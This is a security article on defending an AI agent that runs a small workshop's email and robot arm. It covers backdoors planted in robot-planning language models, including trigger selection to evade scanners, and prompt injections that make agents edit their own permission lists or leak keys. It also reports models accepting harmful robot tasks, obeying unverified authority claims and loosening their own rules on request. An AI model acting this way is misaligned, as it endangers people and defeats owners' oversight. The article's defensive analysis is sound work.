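Xie and Wei-Kocsis first tried to create the backdoor by training the model to choose the wrong action in words. The model did so, but when the software then asked for the structured command, it generally went back to what the user had said, and the car moved correctly. The backdoor worked only after they trained it directly into the structured commands. The car then made the wrong turn in an average of 83% of triggered attempts across four models. The models still handled more than 93% of ordinary instructions correctly, in under a second.

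The training set had about 500 clean examples and 300 with the backdoor. Anyone who looked through it would have noticed that more than a third of the examples were wrong. But the robot builder receives only the finished adapter, and a person cannot read through its weights.

As a defence, Xie and Wei-Kocsis had a second model compare each command with the user's instruction. This cut the attack's success rate to about 20%, but the car then took eight to nine seconds to respond, which is far too slow for a moving vehicle. The workshop's cutting job runs for fifty minutes, so the delay would hardly matter there, but about one bad command in five would still get through. The second model would also miss any change that the arm server made to the job after the check.

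Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025), in *MuTRAP*, attacked an even smaller part of the system. Their household robots share one large model on a central server, which the attacker cannot change. Each robot has its own soft prompt, a short series of learned numbers placed before the user's request to steer the model towards that robot's tasks. The attacker either trains the soft prompt or supplies the examples used to train it.

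The triggers here were made-up words such as "herical". With the trigger, a request to serve an apple produced a plan to put the apple on a board, pick up a knife and cut a hand. The team tested two triggers on each of seven models, and each produced the full harmful plan in 97.3% to 100% of cases. Without a trigger, at least 99.4% of the plans were clean. The team also ran the apple plan on a real arm, with a toy knife and a toy hand.

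An attacker might want several triggers because some scanners look for one unusually strong link between a word and a harmful result. But when Al Nahian and colleagues chose ten triggers by the methods of earlier studies, random other words also set off the harmful behaviour in up to 71.6% of cases, which an owner would soon notice. They therefore used an optimisation method to choose the triggers, which brought the figure down to 2.5%. With twenty triggers, even the least reliable one worked 98.1% of the time.

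The altered planners reportedly perform about as well as before on ordinary tasks, and on average this is right. For one model, average success in a household simulator rose from 68.8% to 70.7%, but success on individual tasks changed much more. Its success at working on a computer fell from 96.9% to 61.5%, while its success at watching television rose from 4.7% to 50.8%. An owner who kept records for each task might have noticed a change, even if it did not look like an attack.

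All the models in the two experiments were small, with nine billion parameters at most, and far weaker than today's best. A stronger model might still be vulnerable, because a backdoor changes how the model responds and does not depend on persuading it.

MuTRAP left defences to later work, and several of the same researchers then helped to develop one. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to judge the robot's plans. Some harmful plans consist of steps that each look harmless. In the paper's example, a robot pours bleach into a cup, moves the cup to a table and later serves coffee in it, with unrelated steps in between. PROTEA goes through the plan one action at a time, ignores irrelevant objects and keeps a running record of the state of the others. When the robot serves the coffee, the record still shows that the cup contains bleach.

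To test this, Altaweel and colleagues inserted harmful behaviours from a set of 91 into 750 ordinary household plans. In the hardest cases, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones. They also tried a simpler method, in which the judge read the whole plan at once. When any of the six judges called a plan malicious, it was right at least 90% of the time. But three of them, Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Phi-4, missed many of the harmful plans. Altaweel and colleagues found that size alone did not explain the misses, and suspect that differences in training played a part.

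PROTEA needs an unaltered judge and an accurate description of the robot's surroundings. It also checks only plans, so it would not flag a plan to cut twenty plates, whatever the arm server does next.

The workshop's model runs on its provider's servers, where a stranger cannot add an adapter or a soft prompt. But a contractor trying to save money could switch the agent to a free model from the internet that has a backdoor neither he nor the owner knows about.

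### Refusals on real arms

Even a model that nobody has altered may approve a dangerous request that an intruder puts in its instructions. In tests published in 2025, every model approved at least one command that could cause serious harm, according to King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence*. The tests used everyday situations such as helping somebody in a kitchen, and the models are now out of date.

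The problem persists in newer models. In its RoboHarm trials, Robocurve gave language models harmful tasks to carry out with real robot arms. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 refused 20 of 100 tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refused 2 of 100. A model that accepts a task may still fail at it, so these figures do not show how often the arms would have hurt someone. However, an owner who relied on either model to refuse would usually not have got a refusal. The difference between the two models is too large to attribute to chance, so the choice of model matters.

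Huang and colleagues describe models that declined a request in words but still produced the commands to carry it out. A harness that runs any valid command would then move the arm, even though the transcript contains a refusal.

Even a model that refused all 100 harmful tasks would not protect against a changed "cut part" tool, because the model would receive only an ordinary order for mounting plates.

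Where a robot has a camera, the model's judgement also depends on the images it receives. Nagaraja and colleagues cite an experiment in which a device fitted between a camera and its computer altered the pictures, and no software check could detect this. The workshop's model has no camera. It sends a fifty-minute job and receives no information until the job ends, so it could not react if somebody reached under the cutter halfway through.

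### Six times the speed

Suppose the intruder changes one number in the arm server so that the arm moves between cuts at 1.5 metres per second instead of 0.25. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, sets a maximum of 0.25 metres per second when a person steers an arm by hand in reduced-speed mode.

The energy of a moving arm depends on its speed v and its effective mass m, which is the mass that somebody in its way would feel. The effective mass varies with the arm's position and load. Taking it as 10 kilograms:

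E = ½mv²

- Before: ½ × 10 × 0.25² = 0.31 joules
- After: ½ × 10 × 1.5² = 11.25 joules

At six times the speed, the arm has 36 times the energy, because energy grows with the square of the speed. The slower arm has about the energy of a one-kilogram weight that has fallen three centimetres, and the faster arm has about that of the same weight after a fall of 1.15 metres. With the same braking force, the faster arm also needs 36 times the distance to stop. People have less chance to get out of its way, because it travels 75 centimetres in half a second, compared with 12.5 for the slower arm.

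At the same energy, a sharp corner does more damage than a padded surface, and a blow to the head is worse than one to the thigh. ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work next to people, therefore sets separate limits on force and pressure for different parts of the body. The workshop's arm also carries a spinning cutter, which could cause a severe wound at either speed.

### Whether the safety functions would hold

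A robot engineer would probably object that nobody's safety should depend on the number in the arm server. Under the current standard, ISO 10218:2025, an industrial robot has safety functions that should work whatever the task program does. One stops the arm if it exceeds a speed limit. A protective stop halts the arm when somebody opens the gate or steps into a monitored area. In manual mode, the arm moves only while the operator holds an enabling switch in its middle position, and it stops if the operator lets go or squeezes hard in fright.

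Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* argues for the same principle, with safety layers that "don't depend on the AI being right". If the functions are truly separate, it doesn't matter whether a dangerous command came from an intruder, a backdoor or an honest mistake.

The ABB arm from 2017 had something close to this. Its safety board could block the robot. The board was made mostly of fixed circuits and relays, and users could not program it. An operator might see a false display and believe the motors were off, but opening the gate would still halt the arm if the gate had a working protective stop. This protection works well against much of what an intruder on the office PC could do.

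Protection from a compromised robot arm depends on its safety functions being present and separate from the software that controls it. In the survey by Quarta and colleagues, 60% of respondents had customised their robots' safety measures, and about 30% found the standard ones too limiting. Some newer robots also had less of the protection in hardware. On ABB's YuMi, a robot designed to work beside people without a cage, the operator switched between manual and automatic mode on a screen instead of with a key. The team did not have a YuMi to test, but the robot's software suggested that an intruder could switch modes without the operator.

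Limits also have to allow for normal work. If the arm often moves at 1.5 metres per second behind a closed gate, the speed limit has to be at least that high, so it will not catch the intruder's new speed setting. The owner then has to rely on the gate, which gives no protection if someone has wedged it open to save time.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *From bits to atoms* that safety engineering traditionally deals with random faults and accidents, while security deals with deliberate attacks. A safety circuit that reliably detects a broken sensor may therefore not detect that someone has changed the safety limit itself. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 added requirements on cybersecurity where it affects a robot's safety.

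### TRITON

The 2017 TRITON attack on a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia showed that intruders would target safety equipment. Like many such plants, this one had separate safety controllers, whose only purpose was to shut the process down if it became dangerous. The intruders reached a computer that could program these controllers and loaded their own code into them.

The attack failed by accident when some of the controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down safely. Nobody was hurt, and investigators looking into the shutdown found the intruders' code. If the code had worked as intended, the plant might have kept running with its safety controllers under the intruders' control.

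TRITON shows that putting safety functions in a separate box does not by itself keep them out of reach, because the intruders at the plant could get from one network to the other. But the case also partly supports the engineer's reply. The controllers reacted to the fault by stopping, as they should. They also had a physical key switch, which someone had left in the position that allows programming. If the key had been turned out of that position, the new code would probably not have loaded.

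The risk to the workshop depends partly on whether the office PC can change the arm's safety settings. If they can be changed only at the controller itself, with a key or a password that is not stored on the PC, an intruder who alters the agent cannot raise the limits. But if the contractor once saved the password in a file next to the arm server's login, the intruder could find it and use it to raise the limits.

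An intruder can stop the arm even when its safety functions work well. Quarta and colleagues note that repeated tampering with the calibration can keep a robot stopped, because the controller reacts correctly every time. The workshop would lose orders, but nobody would be hurt. The danger grows if staff get tired of unexplained stops and start to bypass the safety function that causes them.

### A plate cut slightly wrong

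An intruder could have the arm mill each plate to three millimetres instead of four. The safety functions would not detect this, because none of them measures the plates and the arm would still be working at a normal speed, within its movement limits and behind a closed gate.

The difference is hard to see but weakens the plate considerably. The bending load a flat plate can carry grows with the square of its thickness, and its stiffness grows with the cube. At three-quarters of the thickness, the plate carries about 56% of the load and has 42% of the stiffness. The customer who bolts a motor to it relies on the drawing, which still shows a thickness of four millimetres.

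Quarta and colleagues put such small defects first among their threat scenarios. The maker may suffer losses and damage to its reputation months later, and a defect in a car or aircraft could kill someone. Maggi and colleagues also consider how an attacker could profit from sabotage or a scheme like ransomware, for example by demanding money to reveal which batches are faulty.

The layer that changed determines where the owner should look. If the altered arm server wrote the wrong thickness into the job, she could find the error by comparing the job stored on the controller with the customer's drawing. If someone had altered the calibration of the motors, the job would be correct and the error would appear only in the plates, so she would have to measure them.

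Measuring one plate may be enough to detect wrong calibration, because it tends to affect the whole batch. An altered arm server can spoil just a few plates. If it spoils two out of twenty, measuring three at random finds a bad one only 28% of the time. Measuring all twenty would take perhaps ten minutes, which is reasonable for plates that will carry motors but hard to justify for plates that will carry a sign.

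## Least-privilege permissions

An intruder who changes the workshop's agent gains all its permissions, many of which its work doesn't require. The agent can email anyone, although nearly all its messages go to a few dozen customers. Its file tools can access the settings file, although no order for mounting plates involves opening it.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out the principle of least privilege, which is that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident or error. It also makes misuse easier to trace, because fewer programs could have been responsible. If only the email server can send mail, an owner who finds a strange message in the mail log does not need to suspect the arm server.

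Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend starting from no access and listing what is permitted. Mistakes in such a list are usually noticed quickly, because they block something useful and somebody complains. If the list instead names what is prohibited, a mistake allows access that should be blocked, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

### Permission and authority

Miller and Shapiro point out in *Paradigm Regained* that "privilege" can mean either permission or authority. A program's permissions determine what it may do directly. Its authority also includes what it can bring about through other programs. If Alice may read a file and Bob may not, but Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read the file but not the permission.

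A list of the workshop agent's permissions would not show what it can get other systems and people to do. The agent has no permission to drive the arm's motors, but the arm server drives them at its request. It has no permission to spend money, but the owner orders aluminium based on its report, so a false stock figure can lead her to spend money. Even if the agent cannot write to its own settings, it may be able to email the contractor in the owner's name and ask him to change them.

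Miller and Shapiro compare two ways of copying a file. In one, the user gives the copying program two file names. The program has to open the files itself, so it needs access to every file the user might name. In the other, the user's command window opens both files and passes them to the program, which could do the job without access to anything else. The workshop's harness could likewise open today's report and pass it to the report tool, giving the tool no other access to the disk. An altered version of the tool could then spoil today's report but could not read or change the settings file.

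### The confused deputy

A program that misuses its authority on someone else's behalf is usually called a "confused deputy", a name that comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988). The paper tells a story, which Hardy calls nearly true, about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers shared a compiler that also collected usage statistics, so it had permission to write files in its own directory. The customers' billing records were in the same directory.

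Customers could name a file where the compiler would write its debugging notes. One customer named the billing file. He had no permission to write to it, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records with its notes.

Hardy argues that the code for writing the notes was correct until the compiler received its extra permission. After that, the compiler had authority from both the company and the customer, and could not specify which it was using for a given file. His remedy is to give a program the reference to a file and the right to use it together. The customer could then have passed on only a file that he was allowed to write to.

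Something similar could happen in the workshop without any change to the agent. A customer's email might ask the agent to save the attached drawing under a name already used by last month's production report. The customer cannot write to the workshop's disk, but the agent can, and it would overwrite the report if it followed the request. A tool that can only create new files in an orders folder would prevent this, whatever name the customer chose.

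### A permission set for the workshop

The following permissions would let the agent do nearly all its present work.

| Part | The agent may | The agent may not |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Read the orders mailbox, write drafts, and send to addresses on the owner's list | Send to new recipients, delete mail, or change filters |
| Reports | Add lines to today's report | Edit or delete earlier lines or reports |
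| Robot arm | Start named motions, such as "load sheet", "cut plate" and "park", within fixed zones and speeds | Invent a path, choose a higher speed, or change limits or calibration |
| Its own parts | Read its instructions, skills and settings, and add notes to its memory | Write to its instructions, skills, settings or tools |

The orders mailbox should be separate from the owner's own. She should register her supplier accounts under an address that the agent cannot read, so that it cannot open their password-reset messages.

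The report rule lets the agent correct a mistake only by adding a line. The agent could still add a false line, but an intruder could not use it to rewrite earlier ones.

Least-privilege permissions still leave the agent's memory exposed, because the agent has to write notes there. A false note from an injected email might influence what the agent writes to customers on the list, but it could not add an address to the list.

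Each of the three outputs should have its own credential: a mail token, a login that can add to reports, and a login for the arm. If someone steals the mail token, they cannot use it to operate the arm, and the owner can cancel it without stopping the arm. An altered email server also could not start the arm's spindle.

This separation is easy to undo by accident. If all three credentials are in one file, or in three files that the same Windows account can open, whoever copies one will probably copy the others. Each server should therefore run under its own account and hold only its own credential. Separate credentials give little protection against a changed instruction file, because the agent that reads it can still call all three servers.

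### Where the limit has to be

A permission limit restrains a changed component only if that component cannot rewrite the limit. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described this problem for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer. A hostile user could modify the operating system so that it bypassed or suspended its security controls.

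Sourcegraph's programming agent, Amp, had the same weakness. It could edit the settings file that listed which commands it could run without asking. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack in which a prompt injection got the agent to add commands to that list, or to add an attacker's server to its configuration. Either change led to unauthorised code running on the developer's machine. They propose making such files read-only for the agent and requiring a person to approve any edit.

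A permissions check should cover who could gain the ability to break a rule, as well as who can break it today. In Saltzer and Schroeder's example, finding out whether a user called O'Hara could ever open a file means asking whether he has access now, whether he can change the list of people with access, whether he can change who may change that list, and so on. In the workshop, the agent may be unable to edit the list of permitted recipients at the mail provider. But if the owner's password for the provider is saved in the browser on the office PC, an intruder with access to her account on that PC can log in and edit the list.

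The same rule can therefore be worth very different amounts in different places.

| Place | Example of a limit | Who or what could defeat it | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "Do not write to new recipients" in the instruction file | An injection, an edit to the file, or a model that ignores the line | Anything an altered tool does after the model's request |
| Tool | "Send email" compares each address with a list | The tool's publisher or operator, or anyone who can change its code | Misuse of the mail token by another program |
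| Operating system | The agent's account cannot write to the settings file | Someone with the administrator's password | Whether an email or cutting job is correct |
| Mail provider | The provider refuses addresses that are not on the owner's list | Someone who can log in and change the list | A false statement to a permitted customer |
| Robot controller | The controller refuses motions outside fixed zones and speeds | Someone with the controller's administrative login, or a flaw in its software | A plate milled to the wrong thickness at normal speed |

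Permission limits are weakest when they are set only in the prompt. Christodorescu and colleagues note that a model that correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time still leaves a 1% chance for an attacker to exploit. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried a hundred times would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting through at least once.

The lower rows of the table are harder for an intruder on the office PC to reach, but the checks there have less information. The mail provider receives an address and some text but has no record of the order. The model has the whole order in its input, so it may detect that a reply should not mention another customer's drawing. A prompt rule is still useful against such mistakes, as long as nothing dangerous depends on it alone.

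Limits on motion belong in the robot controller because it is the last component before the motors. The controller's ordinary zone and speed settings do not replace the arm's safety functions. The arm server's login should let the server start motions but not edit them.

### An altered tool and 2,800 copies

Consider a company ten times as busy as the workshop, whose agent sends 400 emails a day. Somebody alters the email tool so that it secretly copies every message to an outside address, as postmark-mcp did. The company notices after a week:

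400 emails a day × 7 days = 2,800 copied emails

At forty emails a day, the workshop would lose 280.

An outgoing mail server that sends only to addresses on a list the tool cannot edit would refuse all 2,800 copies. A rule in the prompt would not stop them, because the model never requested them, and whoever added the copying to the tool could also remove a check inside it. Depending on its settings, the server might refuse the original messages too. That would interrupt the company's business, but staff would discover the problem on the first day.

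The list of permitted addresses does not protect against false messages to permitted customers. If the altered tool also put a thief's bank account number in ten invoices a day, all seventy in a week would arrive. The list also doesn't help if strangers can add themselves to it. If the agent adds everyone who sends an order, an intruder could order one cheap plate and then receive the tool's copies at a permitted address. The owner has to add new names herself or choose who may do it for her.

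The list also works only on mail that passes through the mail server. An altered tool on the office PC could send the text straight to a website, so the operating system or the router should allow that tool to contact only the mail service. The workshop's email tool runs on the tool operator's computers, where the workshop cannot set such a limit. The operator receives the text of every message before the mail provider does and can keep a copy. Least privilege cannot take away information that a component needs for its job, so the workshop has to decide whether to use a remote email tool at all.

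### Checking what a tool does on the computer

Some limits are hard to write in advance, particularly for programming agents, which run many kinds of commands. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) describes a system that addresses this by examining system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. An altered tool with an innocent name and description still has to make a system call to delete a file.

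AgentBouncer intercepts each call before the operating system carries it out:

1. It looks for a decision it has already made in the same task, or a match on a prepared list of 60 permitted kinds of access.
2. If it finds neither, it sends the request to a language model, together with the user's task, the current tool call and the agent's stated reason for it.
3. The model judges whether the access is safe and whether the task needs it. It should refuse anything unsafe. The less necessary the access seems, the surer the model has to be that it is safe.
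4. If the model refuses, the tool receives an ordinary permission error and can carry on with the rest of its work.

A separate part of the system does the same for network requests, where the model can see the web address and usually the content.

In one test, a tool checked a proposed code change, as advertised, then silently deleted a system file containing password data. AgentBouncer blocked the deletion, and the agent finished its task. An earlier system, AgentSentinel, also classified the deletion as harmful, but it reviews events after they happen and then stops the program responsible, so the file was already gone.

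Joos and Pradel created 340 attacks by combining 85 harmful goals with real programming tasks and four delivery methods: a prompt injection, a malicious tool, a planted script and a poisoned project. They measured normal work separately, on 85 tasks without an attack.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Normal tasks solved | Harmless tool calls that failed because of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
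| None | 99.4% | 71.5% | None |
| AgentSpec: fixed rules about tool calls | 28.8% | 63.5% | 25.9% |
| LlamaGuard-Tool: a model judges each tool call | 11.5% | 1.2% | 71.6% |
| AgentSentinel: a model reviews events afterwards | 33.8% | 76.5% | 2.5% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.6% | 72.9% | 0.25% |
| AgentBouncer's prepared list alone, without the model | 0% | 8.2% | 13.9% |

The number of tasks solved with AgentBouncer, AgentSentinel and no defence differed by only a few out of 85, so these differences mean little. The difference in successful attacks is large. For malicious tools, the closest match to an altered tool in the workshop, AgentBouncer reduced successful attacks from all 85 to six.

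Most of the attacks that succeeded were small steps, such as reading a file that might be sensitive. A more worrying group of twenty attacks tried to add malicious code to a file that runs whenever the user opens a command window. Five of them succeeded because the model's input showed that a tool was writing to the file but not what it was writing. An agent's instruction file would pose the same difficulty, since one added sentence can be harmless or disastrous. A fixed ban on writing to that file is the better choice.

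AgentBouncer assumes that nobody has modified the harness. An intruder who can edit the harness could leave AgentBouncer out. It also cannot monitor system calls on another company's computers, so it would not have caught copying by the operator of a remote email server. An injection can also manipulate the model that judges requests by influencing the task description and the agent's stated reason. Attacks that used an injected task succeeded 14.1% of the time, compared with 7.1% for other attacks.

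The trade-off is clearest in the last row of the table, where a short fixed list stopped every attack but also prevented nearly all the work, mainly because it did not let the agent write to the project it was supposed to repair. But Joos and Pradel accept that a fixed list may be enough for work that follows a known pattern. Cutting plates to order is much more regular than repairing unfamiliar software, so the workshop can probably manage with fixed limits and no second model.

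### Borrowed authority

A limit can also fail because the agent receiving an instruction believes what the message says about permission. Zhan and colleagues call this borrowed authority. For example, one agent tells another to open a door and claims that somebody has confirmed the resident is at home. The receiving agent cannot verify the claim from the message, but opens the door anyway. The models in their study opened the door in most of the cases where they should have refused.

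The claim of permission made a large difference to one model, Mistral Small 24B. When another agent told it to unlock the door without the claim, it looked up the state of the home and stopped in 58 of 60 cases. With the claim added, it unlocked the door in 53 of 60 cases and looked up the state in only ten. In most of the other comparisons, the claim hardly mattered because the models already unlocked the door without it.

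More detailed instructions reduced unauthorised door openings but did not prevent them. When the models had the full set of conditions in prose and a tool for reading the home's state, they still opened the door in 25% of the unauthorised cases. In 177 of those 183 cases, the model had read the state showing that it should not open the door. A separate model that only checked requests let through 18% of the unauthorised requests.

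In many of the errors, the models accepted a value that was almost right, such as "Phone" where the rule required "phone", or a reading one or two seconds over the 30-second limit. Some of these errors would do no harm in a real home, so a strict test that counts them exaggerates the danger. But the models given the full rules also accepted 14% of requests in which the value was clearly wrong.

Zhan and colleagues replaced the model's judgement with a small program called Edge SkillGuard. Let s be the sender, a the action, m the text of the message and X the recorded state of the home. The program computes:

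allow(s, a, X) = (every required condition holds) and (no forbidding condition holds)

The message m does not appear in the formula, so no claim in it can affect the result. The messaging system, not the message, supplies the sender's identity. For the front door to open, the home's main agent must have issued this sender a current permit for this door, and a phone, camera or button must have registered a sign of the resident within the last thirty seconds. The program keeps the door closed if a holiday or lockdown setting is on. If any required information is missing, the program refuses the request.

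Language models still translate the written rules into exact conditions, but they do this once, before any requests arrive, and a program checks the result. Of 30 translations, 28 passed at the first attempt and the other two passed after one correction. Mistral Small 24B translated all five sets of rules correctly, although it had granted permission in 88% of unauthorised cases when given the full rules.

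In a test with no real devices connected, the finished program refused all 682 requests that broke a rule and allowed all 150 that did not, taking about a thousandth of a second each. The requests were for locks, garage doors, a siren and a camera. The researchers generated the forbidden requests from the same conditions that the program enforces, so the test shows that the program applies its rules exactly but does not show whether those rules are sufficient. When the researchers removed the two conditions about the resident's presence, the program allowed 24 of 60 requests that the full rules forbid.

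The design also restricts changes to the rules. An automatic update takes effect only if the new rules allow nothing that the old ones forbade:

allow_new(s, a, X) ⇒ allow_old(s, a, X)

Any change that loosens an agent's permission rules needs the owner's approval. In twelve trials, researchers asked models to loosen these rules for convenience. The models complied every time, and a check rejected all twelve results.

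In the workshop, a similar program could allow "cut plate" only if a matching order exists, the gate sensor has reported within the last few seconds that the gate is closed, and nobody has put the arm in maintenance mode. A claim in an email that the owner had approved a rush job would have no effect. Edge SkillGuard's rule language cannot express "less than" for a speed, so the owner would have to list permitted speeds one by one, which suits an arm with a few named motions.

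This would not stop an altered arm server, because Zhan and colleagues assume that the computer that operates the device is intact. If the gate reading passes through an altered server, that server can report an open gate as closed. The sensor should therefore send its readings directly to the checking program, and the controller still needs its own limits.

### Blocked work and growing permissions

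Limits cost money mostly when they stop legitimate work. AgentSpec had a rule against running Python programs, which prevented many attacks but also kept agents from testing their own repairs. One of the checking models in the door experiment refused 40% of valid requests. In the workshop, the limits would mainly affect new customers. If three write in a week, the agent can only draft its replies. The customers then wait until the owner has read the drafts, and some will order from a competitor who answers in ten minutes.

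The checks can be cheap, but they take time. AgentBouncer added about 0.36 US cents and 47 seconds to each programming task, which lengthened the average task by 79%. It limited both by consulting the model for only about eight of the 28,000 decisions in a typical task.

Permission rules are harder to write for agents than for phone apps. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an app has a fixed purpose, so its developers can list the permissions it needs. An agent receives its task in ordinary language, and the next task may need different permissions. If a user asks an agent to post a comment on a project page, the agent needs permission to write in one comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the page, the agent only needs permission to read it. A rule that covers both requests gives the agent more access than either one requires.

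Permissions that look harmless can also be risky. Claude Code once let its agent test, without asking the user, whether another computer was reachable. Christodorescu and colleagues describe how instructions hidden in a file could make the agent use this test to send secret keys to an attacker, by including them in the name of the computer it looked up.

Permissions also tend to grow, because people notice a missing permission at once but may never notice an unnecessary one. At Tymshare, Hardy found that every clause that let programs open more files created security problems in programs that had been safe, while every new restriction broke other programs that people relied on. The last time he wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". With AgentBouncer, permissions grew within a single task. The model allowed a harmless read of one piece of system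 information and extended the permission to the whole folder, and a malicious tool later read another file there.

The workshop's list of recipients would grow in the same way. If it starts with 60 addresses and gains three a week, it will have 216 after a year, including people who bought one plate and never wrote again. The contractor's temporary right to edit the settings may also outlast his job by months. An expiry date on each permission limits this build-up without anyone having to remember to remove old ones. In Edge SkillGuard, permits lapse when the home's recorded state moves to a new version. If addresses lapsed after a year without an order, a customer who came back after thirteen months would have to wait for the owner like a new customer.

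## Code signing, provenance and scanning

Permissions limit what an altered tool can do once it runs, but code signing can stop the workshop's PC from loading it. The publisher attaches a cryptographic signature to a file, which shows who released it and that it has not changed since.

### How signing works

Suppose the company that wrote the workshop's arm server releases a new version. Signing and checking it takes four steps:

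1. The publisher puts the file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length. Changing one speed in the file from 0.25 to 1.5 produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files that share one.
2. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, which it keeps secret.
3. The publisher releases the matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot create them.
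4. Before loading the file, the office PC hashes the copy it received and uses the public key to check that the signature fits.

If f is the released file, f′ the file that arrived, H the hash function and σ the signature:

σ = Sign(private key, H(f))

load f′ only if Verify(public key, H(f′), σ) succeeds

The public key has to reach the PC by a different route from the file. If both come from the same web page, an intruder who replaces the file can replace the key and signature too. The PC also has to refuse unsigned files, or the intruder could remove the signature.

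A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed this exact file, but not that the signer meant well or that the file came from a safe build process (the automated steps that turn source code into a finished package).

### Pinning a version

An old version's signature stays valid even after the publisher releases a fix for a flaw, so an intruder could reinstall the flawed version. Pinning prevents this by making the PC accept only one particular version.

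A pin can specify a version number or a hash. A server's version number can stay the same when the packages it loads change, as happened with the MCP server at Corelight. A list of hashes for the server and every package it loads would have blocked those changes until somebody accepted them.

Pinning works without the publisher's help. A business that had pinned postmark-mcp to version 1.0.15 would never have received the line that copied its email. But pinning also preserves any malicious code that was there from the start, and most of the malicious components in Ox Security's study were already malicious when Ox first saw them. Ordinary security flaws also remain until the owner changes the pinned version.

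### Provenance attestations

A signature on a finished package does not show which source code went into it. A provenance attestation fills this gap with a signed statement of where, how and from what source somebody built the package. For an npm package built on GitHub, the process is roughly as follows:

1. GitHub's build service gives the build a short-lived identity token, which identifies the project and the build instructions.
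2. Sigstore, a signing service for open-source software, checks the token and issues a certificate.
3. The build uses the certificate to sign a statement that names the project, the instructions and the branch (the line of development) that the code came from.
4. The user's computer compares the statement with what the user expects.

The publisher has no permanent signing key that a thief could copy. With trusted publishing, npm can also accept uploads authenticated by a short-lived identity token from the build service, so the publisher doesn't need a stored password either.

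The comparison at the end is essential, because anybody can get a valid attestation for a package built from their own project.

The SLSA framework (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades build processes. As SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains, Build Level 2 requires a hosted build service and an authenticated statement. Level 3 adds isolation, so that one build cannot influence another or reach the signing key. Users then have to trust the build service instead of every developer who can influence the build, as they do at Level 2.

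### Which parts of an agent to check

Publishers mostly sign code, but a line of text can change an agent just as much. The workshop would need to check all of these parts:

| Part | What to hash | Who vouches for it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness and local MCP servers | Program files and every package they load | The publisher | The publisher is dishonest, or somebody has taken over its build system |
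| Tool descriptions | Names, descriptions and accepted values | The owner, when she first accepts the tool | New code behind an old description |
| Skills | Every file in the folder, including scripts and setup documents | The publisher, then the owner | Material that the skill fetches from a website |
| Prompts and other instructions | The text files | The owner | An edit that she signed without reading |
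| Settings | The settings file, including start-up commands | The owner | The same |
| Model files, if the model runs locally | The weights, plus any adapter or soft prompt | The publisher | A backdoor from training |

The table leaves out memory, which the agent adds to every day, and the workshop's own model, whose files are on the provider's servers.

The owner can use one signature for all the files she vouches for. A small program lists each file's name and hash, and she signs the list. The program should reject any file that has changed or is not on the list, because NVIDIA's test of Codex used a new instruction file rather than an edited one. Her private key should be on her phone or a separate device, because an intruder on the office PC could use a key stored there to sign the altered files.

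The program has to repeat the check at every start-up, because files can change after installation. The Mini Shai-Hulud worm, described in Snyk's *TanStack npm packages compromised* (2026), wrote itself into Claude Code's settings. Checking the infected package would not find it there, but checking the settings file would, if the check ran before Claude Code read the file.

The workshop's harness may run for weeks, and the agent opens the cutting skill only when an order arrives. A check at start-up would miss any change somebody made to the skill in between, so the harness should also check each file when the agent reads it.

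### Three attacks

A signature would not have exposed the harmful change in postmark-mcp, because the publisher made it and could have signed version 1.0.16 with the same key as the clean versions. Provenance could have helped earlier, because a user who accepted only packages built from Postmark's own GitHub project would have rejected all sixteen versions of the copy. According to SLSA, an impostor cannot produce an attestation from a project they do not control. But the package would have passed this check if Postmark itself had made the harmful change.

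The thief who released Cline 2.3.0 had a genuine publishing token, so npm accepted the package. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, quoted by The Hacker News, advised users to watch for the "sudden absence" of attestations. A computer configured to require an attestation for Cline could have refused version 2.3.0, because the thief could not obtain one with the stolen token. This check works only if the project's normal releases have attestations. Cline's maintainers have since added support for publishing with short-lived tokens. Plate recommends that maintainers also disable publishing with long-lived tokens, which a thief could otherwise still use.

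Mini Shai-Hulud got past provenance checks as well. On 11 May 2026, eight days before the wave that Carlsen-Phelan described, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a project that makes tools for building websites. The project's security advisory, *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (GitHub Advisory Database, 2026), confirms that the releases used TanStack's genuine trusted-publishing identity and that nobody had modified the project's publishing instructions. Kurmi (2026), whose company StepSecurity discovered the attack, reported in *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* that the packages carried valid attestations. These correctly named TanStack's project, its release process and its main branch, but the attackers had taken over the build while it was running.

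### How a genuine build released malicious packages

The attackers proposed a change to TanStack's code, which any outsider can do. An automated test ran their code with the project's privileges. The code left altered files in a cache, a store of downloaded packages that later builds reuse, where they stayed for nearly eight hours. When an ordinary change to the project started a release, the release process loaded the altered files. The attackers' code then took the build's identity token and used it to upload packages directly to npm.

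Kurmi and Snyk describe the attestations as Build Level 3, but the SLSA project says npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. A Level 3 service must prevent one build from planting files in another's cache and must keep its signing key inaccessible to builds. SLSA's correction is convincing, even though the project has an interest in defending its own standard, because the attack depended on access that Level 3 prohibits.

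Level 3 would not have solved everything. According to SLSA, isolation does not show whether the source code or build instructions are malicious. The framework also does not cover the unsafe test that let the attackers in, and attackers can use similar mistakes to steal publishing credentials.

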